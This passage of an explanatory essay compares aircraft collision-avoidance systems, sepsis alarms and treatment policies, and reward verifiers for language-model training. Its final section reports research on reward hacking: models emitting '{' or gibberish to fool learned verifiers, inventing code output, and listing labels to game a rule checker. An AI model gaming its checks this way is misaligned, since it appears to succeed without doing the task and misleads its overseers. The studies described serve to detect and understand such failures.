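| Reversed advisories | TRAMS | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

ACAS Xa did better on every measure. It reduced both near collisions and alerts, although reducing one usually increases the other. The 54% reduction in near collisions in the SA01 encounters is a poor guide to its overall benefit, because near collisions were about 190 times as common in those encounters as in LLCEM, a statistical model of US airspace built from radar data. SA01 is also the official name for the reversal problem seen at Überlingen. On the two largest sets of encounters, the reduction was 17% to 20%.

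The comparison may favour ACAS X somewhat. Its developers repeatedly ran it on simulated and recorded encounters, compared it with TCAS and adjusted it, so good results on similar encounters are partly due to tuning. The driving planners whose formulas resembled the test score had the same advantage. ACAS Xa has since become an international standard, and *NPA 2023-04* (2023), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), proposed allowing it in European airspace.

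### Encounters that ACAS X handles worse

A change can lower the average risk and still cause new failures, as happened with the repair to TCAS. Lee and colleagues looked for such failures in ACAS X with differential stress testing, a version of adaptive stress testing that compares two systems. They simulated each encounter twice with the same random numbers, once with ACAS X on both planes and once with TCAS. The search program received a bonus if the planes nearly collided when using ACAS X and lost the same amount if they nearly collided when using TCAS.

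They searched from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best runs from each. Among these 27,000 runs, 28 from 10 starting situations contained a near collision under ACAS X. When the researchers swapped the two systems and looked for TCAS failures, they found 39 from 22 starting situations.

Many of the ACAS X failures involved a plane that was turning while climbing or descending very fast. In one, both planes were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. At that speed, a plane covers 350 feet in the five seconds the pilot takes to respond. ACAS X told both planes to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could. It then strengthened its original advice, which brought them back together. TCAS issued no advisory in the same encounter, and the planes passed safely.

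In two other examples, TCAS prevented a near collision by alerting the pilots earlier than ACAS X did. Lee and colleagues attribute some of the failures to ACAS X alerting late, which is also how it avoids unnecessary alerts. A designer could make it alert earlier, but some of those unnecessary alerts would return.

The TCAS failures often involved reversals. In one failure, the planes crossed in altitude three times because the pilots were always responding to advice that had been right a few seconds before. ACAS X gave its advice slightly earlier and did not change it.

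The program searched for failures, and several runs could begin from the same starting point, so these counts aren't failure rates. Lee and colleagues judged all the ACAS X cases to be rare in practice. As in the earlier stress tests, the simulated pilots behaved exactly as TCAS assumes. ACAS X's model allows for more varied responses, so the test probably made TCAS look better than it would with real pilots.

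### Compressing the table into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns, which requires a large table. Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table in about a thousandth of the space. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude. Each network receives the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no advisory.

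The networks imitate the table much as some driving policies imitate people, and a small error can matter if it changes the chosen action. If the table gives a weak left turn a score of 10.0 and a strong right turn 10.2, where lower is better, an error of 0.3 in one score can reverse the choice. The same error would not change the choice if the second-best option scored 50.

A solver can prove that a network's output has certain properties, much as it can prove that no patient matches two dosing rules. Reluplex is a solver for networks that use the ReLU function. To prove, for example, that a network always advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, Reluplex searches a specified range of inputs for one that breaks this rule. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in that range. Each network has 300 ReLU units, and each unit's output can be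 zero or positive, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex rules these out in large groups where it can.

Such a proof covers one output at a time. It doesn't show that the turn is in a useful direction, that the aircraft can turn fast enough or that the network won't change its advice a second later. To prove that an encounter is safe, an engineer has to model how the aircraft move and check the whole sequence of advisories.

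Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided the possible collision states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and checked whether the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier state was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the limit of the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before running the networks.

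They made the task easy for the networks. Sensors were perfect, the aircraft turned immediately as advised, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. The search still found collisions, usually in less than a minute, and these also occurred when the researchers reran the encounters without rounding. (As in the other tests, a "collision" means a near collision, here within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.)

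In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to +180°. These values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input scale, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

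Random testing would easily have missed some of these faults. Among encounters that began with the aircraft at different altitudes, 1.5 million random simulations produced an average of 0.07 collisions, so about 93% of test campaigns of that size would have found none.

Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs was safe when the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. None of the 3.7 million cases led to a collision. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, whose inputs aren't rounded. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, Bak and Tran found a collision with the original networks too.

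It isn't clear how many of the collisions came from the compression, because Bak and Tran didn't run the same encounters with the original table, which may have had some of the same faults. In one collision, a slow aircraft received advice to turn as soon as the intruder came within range, and Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have helped. The experiment does show that training a network to approximate a good policy, and proving that some of its individual outputs are sensible, doesn't guarantee safe encounters. It concerns an early prototype of ACAS Xu, and is not evidence that the table in ACAS Xa or later versions of ACAS Xu have these faults.

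## Hospital sepsis care: scoring rules, risk models and treatment policies compared

Researchers could test TCAS and ACAS X on the same encounters because both give pilots the same kind of advice. The three types of system do different jobs in the care of sepsis, which is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Scoring rules and risk models raise an alarm when a patient may be developing sepsis. Treatment policies, which are still mostly research projects, recommend drug doses for patients who already have it. A hospital can count false, late and missing alarms, but a wrong dose is harder to recognise because nobody knows how the same patient would have done on a different dose. Researchers can therefore compare the kinds of error these systems make, but not their accuracy.

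### Adding up points

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the UK's Royal College of Physicians introduced in 2012, is a set of rules that a nurse can apply without a computer. It gives 0 to 3 points for each of six measurements, and 2 more if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. A breathing rate of 12 to 20 a minute earns no points, for example, while 21 to 24 earns 2 and 25 or more earns 3. Here is a made-up patient:

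| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | no | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.5 °C | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse | 105 a minute | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

A NEWS total of 5 indicates moderate risk and a total of 7 indicates high risk, so this patient needs an urgent review even though none of the readings is alarming on its own. Clinicians use NEWS to look for deterioration of any kind, including sepsis.

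The score has the usual weaknesses of hand-written thresholds, and it ignores the patient's history. A blood pressure of 115 scores no points even if it was 170 that morning. A patient whose oxygen saturation is always low because of lung disease gets points at every check. A revised version, NEWS2, added a second oxygen scale for some of these patients.

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared NEWS with three proprietary AI scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the north-eastern United States. They defined deterioration as death on a ward or transfer from a ward to intensive care, which occurred in 4.6% of stays. To compare alerts, they set each AI score's threshold to give about the same recall per reading as a NEWS threshold of 5.

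| Score | AUROC | Precision per reading | Patients with an alert | Deteriorating patients caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 31.8% | 84.2% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 33.5% | 82.0% |

NEWS beat the Epic index on every measure in the table, but its advantage over the Rothman Index is less clear. NEWS and the Rothman Index had almost equal AUROCs. The Rothman Index missed nearly twice as many deteriorations, but it alerted staff to fewer patients and was better at predicting deaths alone.

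eCART caught almost as many deteriorations as NEWS while raising alerts for 41,540 fewer patients. It is a gradient-boosted model, which adds together many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It also uses dozens of extra inputs, including the highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, so it has some of the history that NEWS lacks. NEWS2 scored 0.831, hardly better than the original.

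Some of the researchers work with AgileMD, the company behind eCART, so an independent comparison would be useful. Staff could see the Rothman and Epic scores during the study, and this may have affected which patients they moved to intensive care. The Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS in two of three earlier studies at other universities, though those studies defined deterioration differently.

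### Two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned weight and converts the total into a probability.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested Epic's model on 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The model raised an alert on 7,183 visits, and in 550 of these the patient developed sepsis within six hours, a precision of 7.6%. It gave no alert for another 3,180 patients with sepsis, so the researchers calculated its recall as 14.7%. That calculation leaves out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts came at other times. Counting them as missed lowers recall to about 10%.

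Counting alerts at any time during the visit raised recall to 41% and precision to 31%, but about half of these alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Ostermayer and colleagues note that an earlier study of admitted patients found 33% recall and 12% precision.

The model used antibiotic orders as an input, which may have been part of the problem. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. An order therefore predicts sepsis well in old records, but an alert based on one gives the doctor little new information.

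Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. They found the threshold that gave a recall of 60% at each system.

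| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarm rate among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The second version performed better at all four sites than the first, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. But a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on infections patients already have when they arrive than on those they catch in hospital, which are more common at large specialist centres.

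The 60% recall also excludes some patients. In the first hour of a visit, the model's predictions are unreliable without a blood count, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If the model had missed all of them, its recall there would be about 42%.

The labels may be wrong too. The study counted sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so it missed patients whose sepsis nobody suspected. A false alert could also lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which would then make the alert look correct. This effect was probably small, since the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably when the hospitals switched models.

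### Why most alarms are false

MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four sites, but Oregon had higher precision. The reason is that sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon. Applying each site's error rates to 10,000 patients gives:

| | MetroHealth | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 180 | 640 |
| Correct alerts (60% of these) | 108 | 384 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,820 | 9,360 |
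| False alarms | 393 (4%) | 1,123 (12%) |
| Precision | 22% | 25% |

Because of rounding, these precisions differ slightly from the published ones. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, the same error rates would give a precision of about 51%.

The calculation is simpler with odds. If a share $p$ of patients have sepsis, then

$$\text{odds after an alert} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false alarm rate}}.$$

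At MetroHealth the odds of sepsis before an alert are about 1 to 55. An alert multiplies them by 15 (the 60% recall divided by the 4% false alarm rate), which raises them to 15 to 55, or roughly one correct alert for every four false ones. For half of the alerts to be correct, an alert would have to multiply the odds by 55. At the same recall, that would require a false alarm rate of about 1.1%.

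These figures count each patient once, but the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of a prediction, precision fell to between 2% and 4%. At that rate, staff would have to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one case.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared counting per patient with counting per prediction at three Boston-area hospitals, using the untuned version of the second model. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. There were about 6 false alerts for each correct one when counting per patient and 24 when counting per prediction.

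Counting by patient makes the model look better partly because it ignores false alarms that a patient with sepsis set off earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger a false alarm, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis.

Hospitals can reduce alerts by muting a patient's alarm for a few hours after it goes off. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. An early false alarm could silence a correct one a few hours later. Without muting, staff may start to dismiss alerts, including correct ones, as doctors do with prescribing warnings.

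### Learning doses from old records

A sepsis alarm leaves the choice of treatment to a doctor. The AI Clinician, a policy that researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere published in 2018, recommends doses of two treatments: intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Letting a program experiment on patients would be unethical, so the researchers trained it on intensive-care records. This is called offline reinforcement learning. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describe the method:

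1. Divide each patient's record into four-hour blocks, and assign each block to one of 750 states according to the patient's readings and medical history.
2. Assign the treatment in each block to one of 25 actions, made up of five levels of fluids and five levels of vasopressors.
3. For each state and action, count how often patients moved to each other state, and turn the counts into probabilities.
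4. Set a reward of +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if the patient dies.
5. Use the probabilities to calculate the expected reward of every action, choose the best action in each state, and repeat until the choices stop changing.

The last step resembles the calculation behind ACAS X. But ACAS X's designers specified how planes and pilots behave, while the AI Clinician's probabilities come from what happened to patients after doctors chose their treatments.

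### Rare doses and lucky patients

Some of those probabilities rest on very few patients. Suppose that in one state, doctors have given each of ten unusual doses to four patients, and that 70% of patients survive whichever dose they get. The true value of every dose is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. But there is a 24% chance that all four patients on a given dose survived, which would make its estimated value 100. The chance that this happened for at least one of the ten is about 94%. A common dose with 1,000 patients will have an estimate close to 40, so the program will nearly always prefer a rare one.

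The error then spreads, because any action that tends to lead to this state also looks better than it is. A program that could treat patients would try the dose and lower its estimate after some of them died, but an offline program never gets this correction. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) warns that a policy may recommend rare actions where the data support them least.

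The AI Clinician's developers tried to prevent this by allowing only treatments that doctors had given fairly often. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues report in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), their reply to Jeter and colleagues, that doctors chose the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. The restriction makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the other 237 states the share was 5% or lower, and even 5% of the records in a state with 200 is only ten.

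Another approach is to show doctors how uncertain the estimates are. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, calculated a range for the value of each treatment. Their system rejects treatments that are clearly worse than its first choice, accepts the rest, and marks those that never occur in the records. At 99% confidence, it rejected 69.9% of the treatments that doctors had given.

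That confidence covers only random variation. It doesn't account for doctors giving more drugs to sicker patients, who are more likely to die anyway. Suppose one state contains 100 mildly ill patients and 100 severely ill ones, because the recorded readings don't separate them.

| | Death rate without the drug | Death rate with the drug | Patients who got the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 10% | 8% | 10 of 100 |
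| Severely ill | 50% | 40% | 90 of 100 |

The drug helps both severely ill and less ill patients. But about 37% of treated patients die, compared with 14% of untreated patients, because most treated patients are severely ill. A program that can't distinguish the two groups will learn to withhold the drug, and more records of the same kind will only reinforce this error. Liu and colleagues found this bias against aggressive treatment and reduced it by redefining the states so that patients in each one were more alike. Redefining the states can't help if the records don't include the doctor's reason for giving the drug.

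### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

For off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's results from old records, researchers mainly use importance sampling, as in the earlier crash-rate example. Here, each patient's record gets a weight that depends on how closely the doctors' decisions match the new policy:

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

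$G_i$ is the total reward for patient $i$, and $\hat V$ is the estimated value of the new policy. Suppose the new policy always gives a drug that doctors gave to one patient in four. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, to represent that patient and three similar patients who were not treated. The untreated patients get a weight of zero.

Long treatments leave few usable records. The average record in the AI Clinician's data had about 14 blocks. If a strict policy agrees with the doctors on 80% of decisions, independently each time, only 4.4% of 14-block records match it throughout. If it agrees on 50%, about one record in 16,000 matches.

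The matching records can also have very unequal weights. Researchers measure this with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is $199^2/10{,}099$, or about 3.9. The estimate from these 100 patients is about as reliable as one from four, and the outcome of the most heavily weighted patient determines about half of it. Zhao recommends that every such study report the effective sample size. The policies that differ most from normal practice are the hardest to evaluate, although they could improve care the most if they are right.

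### The policy that gave no drugs

The AI Clinician researchers repeated their analysis 500 times. Jeter and colleagues noticed from the published results that in most of the repeats, a policy of never giving any drugs scored higher than the doctors did.

The evaluation method makes a policy of giving no drugs look better than the doctors' decisions because that policy matches only the records of untreated patients, who were mostly the healthiest. If 60 of 100 patients go untreated and 5% of them die, while 40% of the 40 treated patients die, the doctors' overall death rate is 19%. The estimated death rate for the no-drug policy is only 5%, because the evaluation gives every treated patient a weight of zero.

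Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician benefited from the same effect. If it disagrees with doctors mainly about the sickest patients, many of the deaths count against the doctors but not against the policy. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug score is misleading but denied that theirs is. The AI Clinician recommends higher doses of vasopressors on average than doctors give, so it hasn't learned to leave patients untreated. They added that when the policy and the doctors disagree, the records provide little evidence about which was right.

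I think this is a good answer to the charge that the policy simply avoids treatment. I still don't find the AI Clinician's high score convincing, because the same method ranked an obviously dangerous policy above the doctors, and the AI Clinician also departs from what doctors do.

Jeter and colleagues' own experiment is weaker evidence. They trained a similar policy on 5,366 patients and described one patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. As Komorowski and colleagues objected, this was one example from a different model, trained only on patients who had received both treatments.

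Jeter and colleagues also wanted the reward to include blood pressure, because a policy rewarded only for survival at 90 days may never learn what vasopressors do. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments can improve such readings while reducing survival. A blood pressure reward would be easier to learn from, but it could also teach the policy to improve the reading in ways that make the patient less likely to survive.

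### What four-hour blocks hide

Vasopressors work almost at once, so blood pressure can change a lot within a four-hour block. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 for an hour, then a doctor starts a vasopressor and the pressure stays at 75 for the next three hours. The average for the block is about 69, above the usual target of 65. The record appears to show a doctor giving the drug to a patient with acceptable blood pressure, and Jeter and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to do the same.

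The state is supposed to describe the patient before the treatment, but here it includes readings taken afterwards, which a policy in use would not have when choosing the treatment. An evaluation on old records won't reveal this mistake if the test records use the same blocks, because their states also include later readings.

The recommended fix is to take the state from the previous block, but this creates a different error. If a patient's blood sugar rises at 2:30 and a nurse increases the insulin at 2:40, the extra insulin now appears to be a response to the normal readings before 2:00, and the rise appears to come after it. In records of real intensive-care patients, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) found this reversal in more than 70% of the paired blood sugar readings and insulin changes that fell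 in the same block.

Frost and colleagues then measured the harm in a simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients. Decisions came at irregular intervals, as they do in hospitals. A trained program acted as the doctor and produced the records, and the researchers trained three kinds of policy on several versions of them. The two that learned from reward clearly outperformed the simulated doctor when trained on the original timings. When trained on four-hour blocks, all three did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records.

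Off-policy evaluation on the blocked records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved. On the original records, its predictions were reasonably accurate for the two policies that learned from reward. A researcher with only the blocked data would therefore have seen a promising policy.

Shorter time blocks helped, but the policies still did worse than with the original timings, even when the researchers filled in the records so that there was a decision every ten minutes. This turned one two-hour infusion into twelve separate decisions, which probably gave errors more chances to compound, as they do in driving.

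The trial concerned insulin, and its decision times were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the size of the effect in sepsis could be quite different. But four-hour blocks are standard in sepsis research, and 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had divided or filled in their records at fixed intervals. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse". Sun later found, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, that steps of one or two hours gave the best results overall, though the pattern varied with the training method.

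### When to start vasopressin

A more recent study avoids some of these problems by addressing a narrower question. Patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second one, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The policy has two possible actions instead of 25, so the data include far more patients for each action.

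The policy was trained on 3,608 patients in California and tested on 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of the test patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin slightly earlier than doctors did, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors had acted as the policy advised. If 40% of the other patients died, 19% lower odds would mean that about 35% of the patients treated as the policy advised died.

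This doesn't establish that following the policy would save lives, because doctors decided who got vasopressin and may have had reasons that the records don't show. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and ran several checks for it. One tested whether the policy seemed to affect whether deaths fell in odd or even time blocks, which it couldn't plausibly change. Such checks can reveal bias but can't prove that none remains. The policy also differs greatly from current practice. At least 64% of the patients for whom it recommended vasopressin never received any, so much of its advice is untested.

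The reward is also questionable. It combined survival with short-term measures, and *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors who read such studies, points out that a death subtracted 20 points while a reduction in norepinephrine added 1. Without discounting, twenty such reductions would offset a death. Vasopressin also raises blood pressure, which lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so the policy could gain these points by starting vasopressin even if the drug did not improve survival. Patients treated as the policy advised had a lower death rate, which is some evidence against this, but that finding depends on the same records and adjustments.

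A randomised trial could separate the effect of the policy from the doctors' reasons for their choices, but such trials are rare in this field. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three had tested their policies prospectively on people, and 45 had relied entirely on old records.

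## Failures when rules, classifiers and policies are combined

Engineers often combine rules, classifiers and policies in one system. A rule base or a classifier can serve as a verifier, which scores a policy's answers to supply its reward. Training can then reinforce answers that the verifier wrongly scores as good. Rules can also override a policy's actions before they do harm, but the protection depends on how well someone has modelled the environment and defined what is dangerous.

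### Rules and models that mark maths answers

When a language model trains on maths or programming problems, it writes several answers to each one. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and a common training method compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the accepted ones score +1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more probable, whether or not they are correct.

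In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of verifier for this job. Rule-based verifiers compare the final answer with a stored one, using hand-written rules about which expressions are equal. Learned verifiers are language models that judge whether the two answers match. The researchers collected 8,000 answers to problems from four maths datasets and labelled them with GPT-4o, whose labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

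Three popular rule-based checkers had a precision above 99%, but their average recall was 86%, so they rejected about 14% of correct answers. They did this because their rules had gaps. For example, a rule may not recognise that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes". The problem got worse as the models that wrote the answers got stronger, because stronger models solved harder problems, whose answers can take more forms. On general science questions, recall fell below 60%.

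Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid that uses a learned verifier only when the rules reject an answer. A model with 7 billion parameters trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3% on six maths tests, 2.3 points more than when trained with the rules alone, but training took about 26% longer.

The researchers then trained the learned verifier further on labelled answers, which raised its precision and recall. But when they used the improved verifier as part of the reward, the reward jumped after about 450 training steps while the true success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Its best version scored 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% reached with rules alone.

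This is partly because the hybrid accepts an answer if either the rules or the model accepts it. It therefore misses fewer correct answers, but one part's mistake is enough for it to accept a wrong one. The rules correctly reject "{", but the hybrid then passes it to the model, which can wrongly accept it.

The researchers also tested verifiers directly with 13 kinds of nonsense answers. In the table, precision and recall are calculated only on answers that the rules had rejected. The last two columns show how often a verifier accepted wrong answers that opened with a confident claim to be correct and wrong answers that consisted of an empty symbol.

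| Verifier | Output | Precision | Recall | Fooled by confident opening | Fooled by empty symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | reasoning | 0.68 | 0.49 | 21.7% | 23.6% |
| The same model after further training | reasoning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| general-verifier | reasoning | 0.90 | 0.86 | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| xVerify-3B | verdict only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

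Accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor predictor of how often misleading answers would fool a verifier. xVerify-3B and general-verifier had the same precision, but confident openings fooled general-verifier about a hundred times as often. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer a verifier's written reasoning, which verifiers that output only a verdict don't produce. Training these verifiers to choose between two verdicts may also teach them to ignore style. In a training run with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgments.

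That was a single run, and a run without exploitation is limited evidence. The original DeepSeek model in the first row accepted many of the nonsense answers, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to discover it.

### Random errors and errors a policy can repeat

A simple noise model shows why some errors matter more than others. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The gap between them is

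$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, and one that guesses has $J = 0$. A checker that rejects 14% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones has $J = 0.86$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this model to derive how the share of wrong answers $p$ changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers therefore die out, and noise only affects how quickly. If $J$ is below zero, wrong answers take over. (If the model never gives a right answer, $p$ is 1 and nothing changes, because there is nothing to reinforce.)

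Experiments on programming tasks confirmed that the outcome changes at $J = 0$. But real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so slow learning can still produce a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that in Rad and colleagues' experiments at $J = 0.3$, models scored 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 with a correct verifier. False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$.

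The noise model assumes that a verifier's errors don't depend on what the answer looks like. Suppose a policy writes "{" once in 1,000 answers and the verifier always wrongly accepts it. The policy's other answers are right half the time, and the verifier judges all of them correctly. It accepts about 0.2% of wrong answers overall, so $J$ is 0.998, which is nearly perfect. But "{" always gets a reward of 1, while the other answers average 0.5. If each round of training multiplies an answer type's share by a factor proportional to its average reward, the ratio of "{" to other answers doubles each round. After ten rounds, "{" makes up about half of all answers.

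A random error can't spread like this because it is equally likely for every kind of answer. The policy therefore gains nothing by repeating an answer that benefited from one by chance.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the difference by adding known faults to a correct verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model opened with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving early. When the accepted word was "python", the model started writing pieces of code and inventing their output. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier.

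The two words had different effects because they tended to appear alongside different habits. Answers containing code were usually worse than average, so rewarding the word also rewarded bad arithmetic. The verifier's initial error rate would not have revealed this. In another test, performance plateaued when the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the right one. Accepting errors in only one direction produced fewer false positives at first but worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to keep erring in that direction.

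False negatives were less harmful than false positives, even in large numbers. One verifier rejected every answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to repeat certain English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic.

Occasional correct verdicts can help. Using a correct verifier at every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required a correct verifier at every second step.

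### Learned rewards before verifiers

Researchers had already met exploitable errors in reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of answers and then score new ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the problem by using a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training pushed the policy towards higher scores from the ordinary reward model, the gold score first rose and then fell. When the policy simply picked the best of many samples, the gold score followed

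$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the policy from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5 and is back to zero when $d$ is 10. Designers often penalise the policy for moving too far, but in these experiments the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance.

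More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, which should delay the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula that accounts for both the amount of comparison data and the distance. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, but they too used a large model as the gold standard, so neither study directly shows when people would start to dislike the answers.

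### Rule-based checkers can be gamed too

Rule-based checkers were appealing partly because they seemed hard to game. Results from Huang and colleagues' checkers supported this, but a rule can still test for the wrong thing.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound. The models were asked for a general rule that separated the two groups, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A checker then ran each proposed rule on the same trains. Some models instead listed the answer for each train, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", and the checker accepted these lists because every train had the right label.

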